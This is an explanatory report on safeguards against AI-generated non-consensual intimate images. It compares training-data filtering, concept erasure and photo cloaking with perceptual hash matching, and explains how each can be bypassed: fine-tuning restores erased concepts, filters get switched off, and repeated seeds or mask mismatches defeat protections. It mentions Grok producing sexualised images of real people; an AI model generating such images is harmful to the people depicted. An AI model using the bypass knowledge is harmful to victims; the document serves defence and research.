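# Stopping synthetic intimate images: safeguards in the image generator compared with hash matching and takedown on platforms

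## How synthetic intimate images are made and shared, and where they can be stopped

A synthetic intimate image is a nude or sexual image or video of a real, identifiable person, made or altered with AI without that person's consent. It is one kind of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which also includes real photographs and recordings made or shared without the consent of the person shown. If that person is a child, the image is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is illegal whether it was produced with a camera or a computer.

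Nobody has a full count of victims. Indicator, which investigates this kind of abuse, and the magazine WIRED mapped incidents in schools and found 88 in 28 countries, affecting more than 640 children. The number of children is a minimum because many of the news articles behind the map don't say how many victims there were. Indicator also cites a UNICEF estimate of as many as 1.2 million affected children in 11 countries.

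Two groups are well placed to stop a synthetic intimate image: those who build or run the AI tool that would make it, and those who run the platforms where others would see it. They can see and do different things, which is easiest to show by following one invented case from beginning to end.

### From a photograph to a re-upload

Anna is 19 and at college. Ben, a classmate, saves a photo of her, fully dressed, from her social media page. The social network has a record that his account opened the picture, as dozens of others did, but saving it doesn't reveal what he plans to do with it. Locking her page would have given Anna only limited protection, because photos of her may be available elsewhere. In a real case at a private school in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, two 14-year-old boys made about 350 images showing at least 59 girls under 18. They used yearbooks, school photographs and video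 calls as well as Instagram and TikTok (Fortune, 2026). One mother told the news agency AFP that the fakes of her daughter came mainly from public photos on her daughter's school's Instagram page (Fortune, 2025).

Next Ben needs a tool, and what others can do to stop him at this stage depends on which one he chooses. He may use a nudification service, which is a website, app or bot that turns an uploaded photograph of a clothed person into a sexual image. He may try a general-purpose hosted model, a generator that runs on its owner's servers. Or, if he is more patient, he may download an open-weight model, whose parameters (the millions or billions of numbers set by training) anyone can copy, run in private and alter. The owner of a hosted model can see Anna's photograph, Ben's instruction, his account and the finished picture. Only the operator of a nudification service can see as much,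 and that operator makes money from the images. The publisher of an open-weight model sees none of this, because Ben runs the model on his own machine.

Other companies provide services that these tools use. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, sort the technologies involved into eleven categories, from training datasets to payment processors. App stores, search engines, advertising platforms, web hosts and card networks can all find out that a nudification service exists and stop doing business with it, although none of them would normally look at Anna's picture.

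The picture is now on Ben's phone, and Anna knows nothing about it. He sends it to six friends in a group chat. If the chat service uses end-to-end encryption, the operator cannot read the picture. If it does not, the operator can check the picture against records of known abusive images, but a picture made ten minutes ago will not be in those records. The friends can see the picture and can guess that Anna never agreed to it. They may report it or pass it on. Platform software cannot stop people from showing the picture to others in person. When a boy in Hingham, Massachusetts, shared a fake image of a middle-school girl on Snapchat, other pupils took screenshots and showed them around in the hallways, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima.

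A week later one of the six posts the picture on a public forum, with Anna's name. The forum's software can detect nudity and may identify the image as probably AI-generated, but it cannot detect consent. This matters especially for adults, as Ding and Suresh (2025) explain in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*. Any sexually explicit depiction of a minor is illegal, so companies can draw on law enforcement databases of known CSAM. An adult's picture doesn't show whether she agreed to it, so somebody has to tell the platform. The usual procedure is notice and removal, in which a victim reports an image and the platform must take it down within a set time (48 hours under the US Take It Down Act).

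People shown in synthetic intimate images can report only the images they find. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, followed a request board on the anonymous forum 4chan for 41 days. Images of one celebrity turned up in 38 threads, but images of private people rarely left the thread where they first appeared, so the people shown may well never learn of them.

Suppose Anna does hear of the post and reports it, and the forum removes it. Meanwhile, a stranger has saved a copy, which he uploads to another site. This is the first point at which software can recognise the picture without anyone's help. A perceptual hash is a short code that a program computes from an image so that similar-looking images get similar codes. A shrunken or recompressed copy should therefore still match. If someone has added the hash of Anna's picture to a hash list, a shared database of the hashes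 of known abusive images, any platform that checks uploads against the list can block the copy before any visitor sees it.

Adding an image to a hash list requires the image file or a hash computed from it, and victims do not always have either. In Hingham, the police told the girl's mother that the best way to get the photo offline was to upload it to a specialist removal website. But federal law prevented them from giving her the image electronically because it showed a naked minor, so they gave her a black-and-white printout.

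### From noise to a picture

Most current image generators are diffusion models. To train one, engineers collect a very large number of captioned pictures and use a program to add random noise to each, a little at a time, until only noise remains. A neural network then learns to reverse the process by estimating the noise in a picture, given the noisy picture, its caption and the noise level. Once trained, it can start from pure noise. The network estimates the noise, a program subtracts part of that estimate, and the cycle repeats, often dozens of times, until a clean picture is left. The caption guides every step because the network learned during training which words go with which shapes and colours.

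A photograph can guide the process too. The program can start from a copy with some noise added, which keeps the composition, or it can keep most of the picture fixed and generate only one region. Ordinary photo editors use the second method to remove passers-by from holiday photos. In both cases the model invents plausible content for whatever the photograph doesn't show, so a synthetic intimate image of Anna combines her real face with an invented body.

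The images a model can generate depend on the images it was trained on. Ding and colleagues describe an early undressing app that, in 2019, could not produce images of men because its maker had trained it only on images of women. The app used an older technique than diffusion, but diffusion models depend on their training data in the same way. This dependence is the reason for training-data filtering, in which a developer removes sexual or illegal images before training begins.

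After a developer trains a model, someone else can train it further on a small set of images so that it reproduces a particular subject or style. The result is called a fine-tuned variant. People often share it as a LoRA, a small file of adjustments that is used with the original model and leaves its parameters unchanged. Illustrators use LoRAs to keep a character looking the same from page to page. The same technique can teach a model one real woman's face, and Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) note in *It Takes a Forum* that 20 training images can be enough. Fine-tuning can also restore what the developer filtered out, so filtering makes misuse harder but doesn't rule it out.

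### The tools since 2017

In December 2017, Reddit users began posting sexual images made with a face-swapping program that put well-known women's faces onto other bodies. The programs of that period needed hundreds or thousands of photographs of the target and an operator with some skill and plenty of time, so in practice the targets were famous.

Two image generators released in 2022 differed in how much control their developers kept over the safeguards. OpenAI introduced DALL-E 2 in April as a hosted model. The company reported that it filtered sexual content out of the training data, blocked explicit requests and celebrity names, checked finished images, and suspended suspicious accounts (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, *Video Deepfake Abuse*, 2025). In August, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with open weights. It came with a licence and a filter for sexual content, but the filter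 was separate from the model, and anyone who had downloaded the system could switch it off.

Every request to a hosted model passes through the owner's computers, so the owner can refuse it, withhold a finished picture, close an account, or quickly tighten the rules when a weakness is found. A publisher of open weights loses these controls on release. It cannot see requests or recall copies of the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the spread of risk after such a release as irreversible and the safeguards as relatively easy to remove. Any protection the publisher wants an open-weight model to have must be in its parameters before release.

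Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2, a hosted model from 2022, at scale to make sexual images of particular people, although they report that researchers later got some sexual content past its filters. Derivatives of Stable Diffusion, by contrast, became common tools for this purpose. The comparison suggests that hosting limited abuse, but outsiders cannot inspect OpenAI's logs, so some misuse may not be publicly known. Hosting also doesn't guarantee that a company will refuse such requests. Around the start of 2026, the hosted chatbot Grok produced sexualised pictures of real people in very large numbers.

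The number of photographs needed to depict a real person kept falling. A personalisation method that appeared in September 2022 needed three to five, so ordinary people with a few snapshots online could be targeted. By 2025 and 2026, one was enough. Hany Farid, a digital forensics professor at Berkeley, told the Wall Street Journal that the threat now extends to "anyone who has a single image of themselves online". Open-weight models can also animate a single photograph into a video. Most of the videos that Cui and colleagues collected came from one such model, and most were roughly five to eight seconds long. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that runs a hotline for reports of CSAM, counted more than 3,400 AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from about a dozen the year before.

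### Two families of safeguard

Generator safeguards are meant to prevent the image from being made. They include training-data filtering, refusals, and concept erasure, in which a developer changes the parameters of a trained model so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, such as nudity. Platform safeguards apply after the image has been made. Platforms match images against hash lists and remove images when notified about them.

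If Ben's tool blocks his request, Anna is spared everything that follows, including having to find out. But the block applies only to that tool, and Ben can open another. A hash works on every platform that uses the list, whichever tool made the picture, but only after someone has got hold of the picture and listed it. By then the six friends have seen it. The hash also covers only that image, so if Ben uses the birthday photograph to make a second picture that looks different, the listed hash will not match it.

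Ding and Suresh criticize both approaches. Many generator safeguards, such as keyword blocking, assume that a user types a request and that the company would rather refuse it. But a nudification service may need only a photograph, and it exists to make sexual images. Removal relies on victims to report images, though some cannot face a long procedure or do not want to report at all, and it does not stop new images from being made. Ding and Suresh also doubt the value of labels that mark a picture as AI-generated. A label helps against a forged political speech because the harm comes from people believing it, but many tools already mark their sexual images as fake and the women shown are still harmed.

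### Four questions for every safeguard

How much a safeguard can prevent depends on the share of cases that pass through it. Even if a hosted model refuses every request for synthetic intimate images, people can still make them with other tools, and hash matching can't stop images from spreading in chats that no one checks against the hash list.

Recall is the share of images a system catches out of those that reach it and should be caught.

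The measure of wrongful blocking is precision, the share of flagged images that the system was right to flag. Precision can be poor even when the error rate is very low. For example, a million uploads might include 100 abusive images. A system that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other uploads will flag about 1,090 images, of which only about one in twelve will be abusive. The rest might be medical pictures, paintings, or photographs of themselves that adults chose to share.

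And what do people do next? Displacement is the movement of users to another tool or site when one is closed to them. For a generator safeguard the arithmetic is simple enough to write down:

share of images prevented = share of cases reached × recall × (1 − share of blocked users who succeed elsewhere)

If, to use invented numbers, a generator would otherwise make 20 per cent of all such images, refuses 90 per cent of the attempts, and loses half of the refused users to other tools, it prevents 9 per cent of the total. The formula does not fully apply to hashing, because the image already exists and the victim has to live with it. Blocking an upload only prevents more people from seeing it.

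Displacement is the hardest of these quantities to measure. After Reddit banned its main face-swapping community in February 2018, many members moved to a dedicated site. That site shut down in May 2025 after a service provider cut it off, within a week of the House of Representatives passing the Take It Down Act. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tracked three other forums through that spring and summer. It used each forum's activity in other kinds of pornography to estimate how much synthetic material users would have posted without these events. Actual activity rose above the estimate on all three forums. However, the rise began before the shutdown on one forum, and the study does not subtract the activity lost when the site closed. It is therefore better evidence that people moved than that total activity stayed the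 same.

Users also differ in how easily they can switch tools. Medeiros and colleagues found that technically skilled users, who run and adapt open models themselves, were concentrated on one forum. Less skilled users were concentrated on another, where advertisements for commercial nudification apps were common. A skilled user who loses one tool has others on his own computer. Ben, who wanted a picture in two minutes, might look for another app or lose interest. Kamachee and colleagues base much of their case for imperfect safeguards on people like him.

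## Experiments on models: training-data filtering and concept erasure

A developer can filter the training data before building an image generator, or erase a concept from the finished model. Both safeguards come with an open-weight model when someone downloads it, unlike the filters a company puts around a hosted model.

### From billions of links to a training set

Many large collections of training images begin as lists of web links to pictures, each paired with the text that appeared next to the picture. One of the best known is LAION-5B, a list of about 5.8 billion such pairs from the non-profit LAION. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion on parts of it. Checking every picture at one per second, day and night, would take a person more than 180 years, so developers use software instead.

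Developers can filter training data with a classifier, a program that has learned from examples to tell sexual pictures from others. It gives each picture a score between 0 and 1, and the developer discards every picture that scores above a chosen cut-off. Suppose a pornographic photo scores 0.99, a photo of a family at the beach 0.30 and one of a woman in an evening dress 0.12. A cut-off of 0.98 removes only the pornographic photo, while a cut-off of 0.1 removes all three, so a model trained on the remaining pictures sees fewer human bodies of any kind.

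For CSAM, the developer can also compare every picture with the hash lists of child-protection organisations, which is a more certain check. Some of these lists contain cryptographic hashes, which match only identical files, unlike perceptual hashes.

The developer then trains the model from scratch on the remaining data. Training the filtered Stable Diffusion 2 took 150,000 hours of graphics-processor time, according to *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023). If the developer later finds that the filter missed something, they have to pay for the training again or look for another remedy.

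### LAION-5B and its re-release

LAION had filtered its list before publishing it, but some illegal material got through. David Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, searched for it with both kinds of hash, with classifiers, and by looking for pictures similar to known ones (*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, 2023). The researchers never viewed the abuse images themselves, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where it could, according to the Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. The researchers examined more than 32 million entries, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* reports that they found 3,226 suspected items, of which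 outside experts confirmed 1,008.

LAION (2024) withdrew the list in December 2023 and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. Its partners, the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre, gave it 16.2 million hashes. LAION had computed hashes of its own pictures in early 2023 to stop anyone from swapping the pictures behind the links, so its staff could find matches without opening any links. They removed 2,236 links, including Stanford's 1,008.

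LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit because many of the links were probably dead, but the figure covers only material its partners already knew about. LAION's matching relied on cryptographic hashes, so altered copies of listed pictures and pictures nobody had reported could have stayed in the dataset.

LAION's classifier had scored the overwhelming majority of the matched pictures above 0.99, meaning they were almost certainly sexual, but it could not identify them as illegal. For the re-release, LAION also used the scores to remove pictures. In one version it dropped about 65 million entries that scored above 0.95 and had suspicious words in their text. In a stricter version it lowered the cut-off to 0.45 and removed 176 million, or 3 per cent of the original list.

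Hash lists of CSAM don't cover intimate images of adults. Thiel's report, as quoted by 404 Media, mentions that the dataset also contained intimate images published or gathered without consent. Only the score-based filter could have removed those, along with every other image it classified as pornographic.

### The heavier filter of Stable Diffusion 2

Stability AI had by then tried a far stricter cut-off. Its *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* gives a value of 0.1 for the model released in November 2022. Fortune (2022) reported that Emad Mostaque, the founder, told users the company had to block either images of children or pornography, because a model that could generate both was likely to cause trouble.

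Gandikota and colleagues measured the filter's effect with 4,703 prompts from I2P, a benchmark of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures even though many never mention nudity. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and in 417 of those from version 2.0, a drop of almost half. But version 2.0 also had a new text encoder (the part that turns a caption into numbers), so the filter may not account for the whole drop.

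Ordinary pictures of people got worse. In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), Stability AI reported that buildings, interiors and landscapes had improved, but acknowledged that the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". Users had to work harder to get a decent human figure. Within weeks the company trained the model further with the cut-off loosened to 0.98, according to its notes for version 2.1, and advertised better anatomy and hands.

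Some users had also protested at the missing nudity. According to The Decoder, Mostaque reassured them that anyone could put it back by fine-tuning the model. The filter could not prevent such fine-tuning.

### Combining what a model learned separately

Filtering a type of image out of the training data may not stop a generator from producing it, because the generator learns features that recur across many images and can combine them in response to a caption. A model that has seen astronauts and horses only in separate pictures can still draw an astronaut on a horse. Similarly, a model that has learned what children look like and has also learned adult sexual content may combine the two without having seen any CSAM. Child-safety organisations therefore advise developers to keep images of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual material, and OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the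 companies that have pledged to follow such advice.

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested the previously open question of whether filtering children out of training data works. They first compared more than 20 automatic ways of detecting children in captioned pictures. The best found 94 per cent, which would leave millions of pictures of children in a dataset of billions. They then trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of two public datasets. For legal and ethical reasons they could not try to generate abuse material, so they used a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses. If the filter worked, the model would be able to generate glasses but not a child wearing them. Human raters judged the pictures.

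The filter made the combination harder to produce, but a user could still produce it with high probability within 12 attempts. The children in these pictures looked at least six years older than those in pictures from the unfiltered models. Fine-tuning removed most of the remaining protection and could restore the concept even after a perfect filter. The filtered models were also worse at drawing playgrounds and less likely to depict a young woman when asked for a "woman" or a "mother".

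Creţu and colleagues conclude that current child filters offer limited protection for closed models and none for open ones. The reason for the difference is partly arithmetic. If a single attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If r, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 25 per cent, a user needs 11 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. If a safeguard cuts r to 1 per cent, the user needs 299. This is a great improvement on a hosted model, because the owner can close the account long before the 299th attempt. On a private computer, each attempt takes seconds and no one monitors how many the user makes.

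Creţu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which one filter did withstand direct prompting. Its developers removed all people from the training data and could not then get the model to draw any person, though few customers would want a model with that limitation.

The case of an adult like Anna differs from this experiment because her face comes from Ben's photograph, so no filter on the training data can keep it out. The developer can only remove nude images from the training data, which made Stable Diffusion 2 worse at drawing ordinary human figures. The developers of the video model Wan also reported filtering their data, yet Wan is still the model most used to make abusive video.

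### Erasing a concept by retraining

Concept erasure starts from a finished model, so it avoids the expense of training a new one. In 2023 Gandikota and colleagues introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), a method that requires only the name of the concept and no new pictures.

A diffusion model can estimate the noise in a picture with or without a caption. Write e(x,t) for the original model's estimate when it receives a noisy picture x at noise level t and no caption. Write e(x,c,t) for its estimate when the caption names the concept c, here "nudity". The edited model should give this estimate when someone asks for c:

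e(x,t) − η[e(x,c,t) − e(x,t)]

The first term is the original model's prediction without a prompt. The term in brackets is the change in that prediction when the prompt is "nudity". A generator normally adds a multiple of this change to make the picture match the prompt. ESD subtracts a multiple instead, so that the prompt "nudity" steers the picture away from nudity. The strength η sets the size of the multiple subtracted.

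A real estimate consists of thousands of numbers, but this example uses one. The original model gives 0.50 without a caption and 0.70 with the word "nudity", so the word contributes 0.20. The new target is 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 at strength 1 and 0.50 − 3 × 0.20 = −0.10 at strength 3.

To train the new model, the developer makes two copies of the old one and freezes one of them. A program calculates the target from the frozen copy's two estimates. The other copy initially outputs 0.70, as the original would, so its squared error is (0.70 − 0.30)² = 0.16. Training adjusts this copy's parameters to reduce the error over many noisy pictures and noise levels. Gandikota and colleagues made 1,000 such adjustments.

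In terms of probability, the formula divides the original probability of each picture by the η-th power of the probability that it shows the concept. If the original model was equally likely to make two pictures, and assigned one a 90 per cent probability of showing nudity and the other 10 per cent, ideal erasure at strength 1 would make the first picture nine times less likely than the second. At strength 3, it would be 9³, or 729, times less likely. Actual training only approximates these ratios.

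Which parameters the developer changes also matters. Changing only those in cross-attention, the part of the network that connects words with regions of the picture, works for erasing a named painter's style. But nudity can appear when nobody has asked for it, so to erase it the researchers changed the parameters outside cross-attention, which affect the picture whatever the caption says.

On the I2P prompts, ESD at strength 1 reduced the number of pictures with exposed body parts from 796 to 134, a fall of 83 per cent and a much larger reduction than Stability AI had achieved by filtering. Higher strengths removed slightly more, 88 per cent at strength 3 and 92 per cent at strength 10, but did much more damage to unrelated pictures. Gandikota and colleagues had each model draw ordinary objects such as golf balls and parachutes, and tested whether image-recognition software could still identify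 them. The software's accuracy fell by 7 per cent at strength 1, 14 per cent at strength 3 and 34 per cent at strength 10.

### Editing the attention weights in one step

Retraining adjusts a model's parameters gradually. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) presents UCE, a method that calculates the change directly in less than a minute. UCE edits the cross-attention weights, which are matrices (tables of numbers) that convert each word of a prompt into signals for the rest of the network. If the list of numbers c represents a word and W is the matrix, the signal is W·c.

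UCE looks for a new matrix W that makes the following sum as small as possible:

(sum over concepts to erase of ‖W·c − v‖²) + (sum over concepts to keep of ‖W·c − W_old·c‖²)

Here v is the signal that the developer wants in place of the old one. For nudity, v is the signal for an empty prompt, so the model should treat the word as if the user had typed nothing. The second sum penalises any change to words that the developer wants to keep. This is a least-squares problem, like fitting a straight line to points on a graph, and it has a closed-form solution, which means that a single formula gives the exact answer.

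A toy example shows where side effects come from. Suppose each word is a pair of numbers, and the original matrix doubles the first, triples the second and adds the results. "Nudity" is (1, 0) and gives 2, while "beach" is (1, 1) and gives 5. The developer wants "nudity" to give 0 and "beach" to stay at 5. A new matrix that multiplies the first number by 0 and the second by 5 does both exactly. But it also changes the result for "towel", which is (0, 1), from 3 to 5, even though "towel" was on neither the list of words to erase nor the list to preserve.

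On the I2P prompts, UCE reduced nudity by 49 per cent and ESD by 64 per cent, but UCE changed unrelated pictures less. On a scale of visual difference where 0 means no change, its pictures scored 0.12 and those of ESD 0.23. The original ESD paper had reported an 83 per cent reduction for ESD, although both papers have the same first author and used the same prompts and nudity detector. Results for the same method can evidently differ by nearly 20 points between papers, so percentages from different papers are not closely comparable.

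*Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* points out that closed-form edits represent a concept by a few phrases that name it. This is a weakness because the concept can enter an image in other ways.

A developer could also try to erase specific people from a model instead of nudity. UCE can remove up to about 100 artists' styles before general image quality suffers, but at 500 the images deteriorate badly. If erasing faces works similarly, a developer could protect a limited number of celebrities. This would not protect Anna, because the model cannot produce her face from her name and Ben supplies the face himself.

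### What newer evaluations count

In most of the more recent tests, researchers run a fixed set of prompts through a model before and after erasure, count what a nudity detector finds, and check whether ordinary pictures have deteriorated. *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model* (2025) counted exposed body parts rather than pictures. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 1,234 before erasure and 372 after UCE. The paper's own method, ErasePro, left 224 in a gentle version and 180 in a strong one. The strong version did more damage to ordinary pictures, scoring 29.64 against the gentle version's 27.33 on FID, a measure of how far generated pictures differ from real photographs (lower is better).

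The 85 per cent reduction is probably a real improvement, but 330 of the original 1,234 body parts were armpits. *VisualErase* (2026), which trained its own erasure method on 109 pairs of nude and clothed pictures, also found that the detector, NudeNet, often flags censored or non-explicit pictures. These false alarms can make erasure look less effective than it is, because they remain in the count after the nudity has gone.

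Testing each prompt only once can make concept erasure look more effective than it is. A generator starts from random noise, and a prompt that gives a harmless picture from one starting point may give a nude from another. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) therefore tested 200 nudity prompts from a fixed starting point and then from 20 random ones. If an erased model fails on 5 per cent of starting points, a test with a single start will usually find nothing wrong, but a user who tries 20 has a 64 per cent chance of at least one failure.

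*ActErase* (2026) compared its method with six others on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and found that its own left the fewest exposed body parts and kept the best image quality. ErasePro's strong version also performed best in its developers' comparison. Researchers who introduce a method often report such results, so the ranking deserves less trust than the general pattern. Erasure removes a large majority of the nudity that standard prompts produce, and stronger erasure tends to reduce image quality more.

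Most of these experiments used versions of Stable Diffusion from 2022. Many newer generators use flow matching, in which the network estimates the direction from noise towards a picture, rather than the noise itself. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) adapts concept erasure to these models by rewarding them during training for leaving the concept out.

### What further training brings back

Gandikota and colleagues argued that ESD would make it safe to distribute a model's parameters, because users could not easily get around the safeguard even with access to them. Later experiments have not supported this, though it was a reasonable hope in 2023, when the main alternative was a separate filter that anyone could switch off.

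*Unstable Unlearning* (2024) examined what happens when a model is trained further after a concept has been erased. The researchers used MACE, another erasure method, to remove ten celebrities from Stable Diffusion, then fine-tuned the model. Software could recognise the celebrities again 16 per cent of the time after training on a small set of data, and 12 per cent after a very short training run. Larger sets and longer runs raised these rates. The researchers also erased cars, trained the model further, and found that a request for an aeroplane could produce a car. An erased concept can therefore return even for a user who is not seeking it.

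These figures are for faces and cars, and nudity may return at a different rate. Researchers have also deliberately recovered erased concepts in several kinds of model. Erased concepts probably come back because erasure mainly changes how the model gets from a word to a picture and leaves much of the visual knowledge in place.

Some work on new methods does not address this problem. *TEA* (2026) considers attackers who choose their prompts carefully, including some who can read the model's parameters, but it excludes attackers who change the parameters and leaves resistance to fine-tuning for future work. That limit is sensible for a hosted model, which users normally cannot alter, but for an open-weight model it leaves out the people who most need stopping.

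A smaller line of research tries to make models hard to retrain. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes IMMA, a method that Zheng and Yeh proposed in 2023. Before release, the developer simulates the fine-tuning that someone misusing the model might attempt, then adjusts the model's parameters so that this fine-tuning works poorly. IMMA targets personalisation, the kind of fine-tuning that trains a model to reproduce a particular woman's face. If it worked reliably, it would protect people the developer has never heard of, which erasing names cannot do.

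Creţu and colleagues suggest that a defence should make adapting a protected model take about as much effort as training one from scratch. Adapting a model now typically takes less than an hour on a small graphics processor, while training Stable Diffusion 2 took 150,000 processor hours. A defence that raised the time from one hour to a hundred would deter someone like Ben, but one skilled person could still do the work and share the adapted model.

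Even a fully successful safeguard would not affect the older models that people already have. Resistance to fine-tuning also does not help when a tool works from a single photograph without further training.

### Changing the photograph instead

If developers cannot secure every model, people may still be able to protect their own photographs. Several research groups have proposed adding a barely visible pattern to a picture before its owner posts it. The pattern is meant to confuse an image generator so that later edits fail. This would be one of the few protections that do not depend on the goodwill of the generator's developer.

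Until recently nobody had tested these patterns against nudification. Their inventors had tried them on harmless edits that leave the body unchanged, such as putting a person in front of a new background, whereas nudification keeps the face and replaces the body. Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues (2026), in *BodyBench*, built a test for nudification. Because no one could ethically run real people's photographs through it, they generated 648 pictures of clothed adults who do not exist. The pictures cover two genders, 27 nationalities and four settings, with three pictures of each combination. Each picture comes with 11 masks, which mark the area an editor will replace.

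The four protections tested were PhotoGuard, DiffusionGuard, AdvPaint and DiffVax. Two automatic checks, one for exposed body parts and one for bare skin, gave each edited picture a sexualisation score from 0 to 2. The protection score is 1 minus half the sexualisation score, so a protection score of 1 means the checks found nothing sexual.

In the most favourable case, where the editor replaced exactly the region the protection had been computed for, AdvPaint scored 0.951, DiffVax 0.641, DiffusionGuard 0.420 and PhotoGuard 0.328. Unprotected pictures scored 0.489 because the editing sometimes failed by itself, so DiffusionGuard and PhotoGuard did worse than no protection on this measure. DiffVax did better than those two but left plainly visible noise.

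A person who protects a photo can't know which region somebody will later replace. As the mismatch between the expected region and the replaced one grew, AdvPaint's score fell to 0.739, then 0.457 and finally 0.283. Ordinary editing software introduces such mismatches by default, so a misuser could weaken the protection without knowing it was there. The score of 0.739 is still much better than the 0.146 for unprotected pictures edited in the same way, so AdvPaint does seem to have a real effect. But it is hard to recommend because its strength depends on which region the misuser chooses to replace.

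The benchmark also measured whether face-recognition software could still match the edited picture to the original. PhotoGuard, DiffusionGuard and AdvPaint all reduced the match score from about 0.6 to about 0.1 when the regions coincided. This could be a partial success, since an unrecognisable picture does less harm to the person, or the pattern may only interfere with the software. The face in such an edit comes from the original photograph, so Anna's classmates may still recognise it easily.

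Earlier studies mostly judged protections by how much they changed the pixels of the edited picture. Qiwei and colleagues found almost no correlation between two standard measures of this kind and their own score (−0.16 and −0.18). A protection can greatly alter the background and colours and still leave a convincing nude.

Qiwei and colleagues ran all the edits on one older open-weight model, the one for which researchers had designed and tested these protections. Their results therefore cannot be used to predict how well the patterns would work against current nudification services. They do not claim that protection is impossible, and they have published the benchmark so that others can design for the real threat. Even a pattern that worked would protect only photographs that someone had applied it to before posting.

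## Theory and laboratory tests of perceptual hashing

If Ben's tool makes the picture anyway, platforms can still try to recognise copies by hash matching. The copies that reach a platform often differ slightly from the listed file, so whether they match depends largely on how the hash responds to small changes.

### Exact and approximate matching

A cryptographic hash such as MD5 scrambles a file's data so thoroughly that changing one pixel gives a completely different code. This makes accidental matches extremely rare and searches fast. Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019) point out in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* that a program can rule out 99.6 per cent of a list after comparing the first eight bits of each code. They worked in a joint laboratory of the Australian Federal Police and Monash University, and describe how pictures in police cases change as people share them. Someone adds text or a watermark,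 or an app converts the file to another format, and any of these changes stops the MD5 code from matching.

Perceptual hashes are meant to survive such changes. The best known is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed with Dartmouth College in 2009 and licenses mainly for finding CSAM. Facebook released a free alternative, PDQ, in August 2019. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) credits an older hash, pHash, as the inspiration for PDQ. Anyone can inspect PDQ's code, so researchers have tested it far more openly than PhotoDNA.

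### How PDQ works

PDQ first reduces each pixel to its brightness and averages neighbouring pixels to shrink the picture to a grid of 64 by 64 values. Resizing has little effect on the hash because a large photograph and a reduced copy produce almost the same grid.

The next step is a discrete cosine transform. It describes the grid as a sum of wave patterns of light and dark, and calculates the strength of each pattern. Leaving out a scaling factor, the strength is

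F(u,v) = Σ b(x,y) · cos[π(2x+1)u/128] · cos[π(2y+1)v/128]

Here b(x,y) is the brightness at column x and row y, and the sum runs over all 4,096 points of the grid. The numbers u and v count how many times the pattern switches between light and dark across and down the picture. Patterns with small u and v describe the broad layout, such as a pale figure in front of a dark wall, while those with large u and v describe hair, fabric and the speckle that heavy compression leaves.

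PDQ keeps 256 of the slow patterns, 16 values of u by 16 of v, and drops the rest. It finds the median of the 256 strengths and writes 1 for each strength above the median and 0 for the others. The result is a 256-bit code in which half the bits are normally ones. PDQ also gives each picture a quality score, because a nearly uniform picture has too few features for a reliable code.

Suppose a miniature version of PDQ kept only eight strengths, and a picture gave

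9, −4, 6, 1, −7, 3, −2, 5

The median is 2, so the code is 10100101. A compressed copy might give slightly different strengths:

8, −4, 6, 2.5, −6, 2, −2, 5

Now the median is 2.25 and the code is 10110001. It differs from the original's code in two places, because one strength has risen above the median and another has fallen below it. The number of differing places is called the Hamming distance. An unrelated picture with the code 01100110 is at distance 4 from the original, which is the average distance between two random 8-bit codes. If the system counts any distance of up to 2 as a match, it matches the copy to the original but not the unrelated picture.

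For the full 256 bits, the usual limit is 31. This is the default in the documentation of one PDQ implementation on pkg.go.dev, while Dalins and colleagues used 30. The two limits are practically the same, because two codes with exactly 128 ones each always differ in an even number of bits, so hardly any pairs are 31 apart.

### The chance of a false match

With eight-bit codes and a limit of 2, two random codes would match 14 per cent of the time, which would be useless. Longer codes make chance matches much rarer. If each of the 256 bits were an independent coin toss, the probability of a distance of 31 or less would be

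[C(256,0) + C(256,1) + … + C(256,31)] / 2²⁵⁶ ≈ 8.3 × 10⁻³⁸

where C(256,i) is the number of ways to choose which i bits differ. That is about 1 in 10³⁷. A platform could compare every picture ever taken with every other and expect no accidental match.

Hashes of real pictures don't behave like independent coin tosses. McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, compared about 50 million random pairs from a collection of a million Flickr photographs. The average PDQ distance was 128 bits, the same as for coin tosses, and the spread was only slightly wider. But the closest pair was 10 bits apart. The researchers had removed only exact duplicates, so this pair may have been two nearly identical shots. Even so, independent bits would essentially never produce such a close pair in 50 million attempts.

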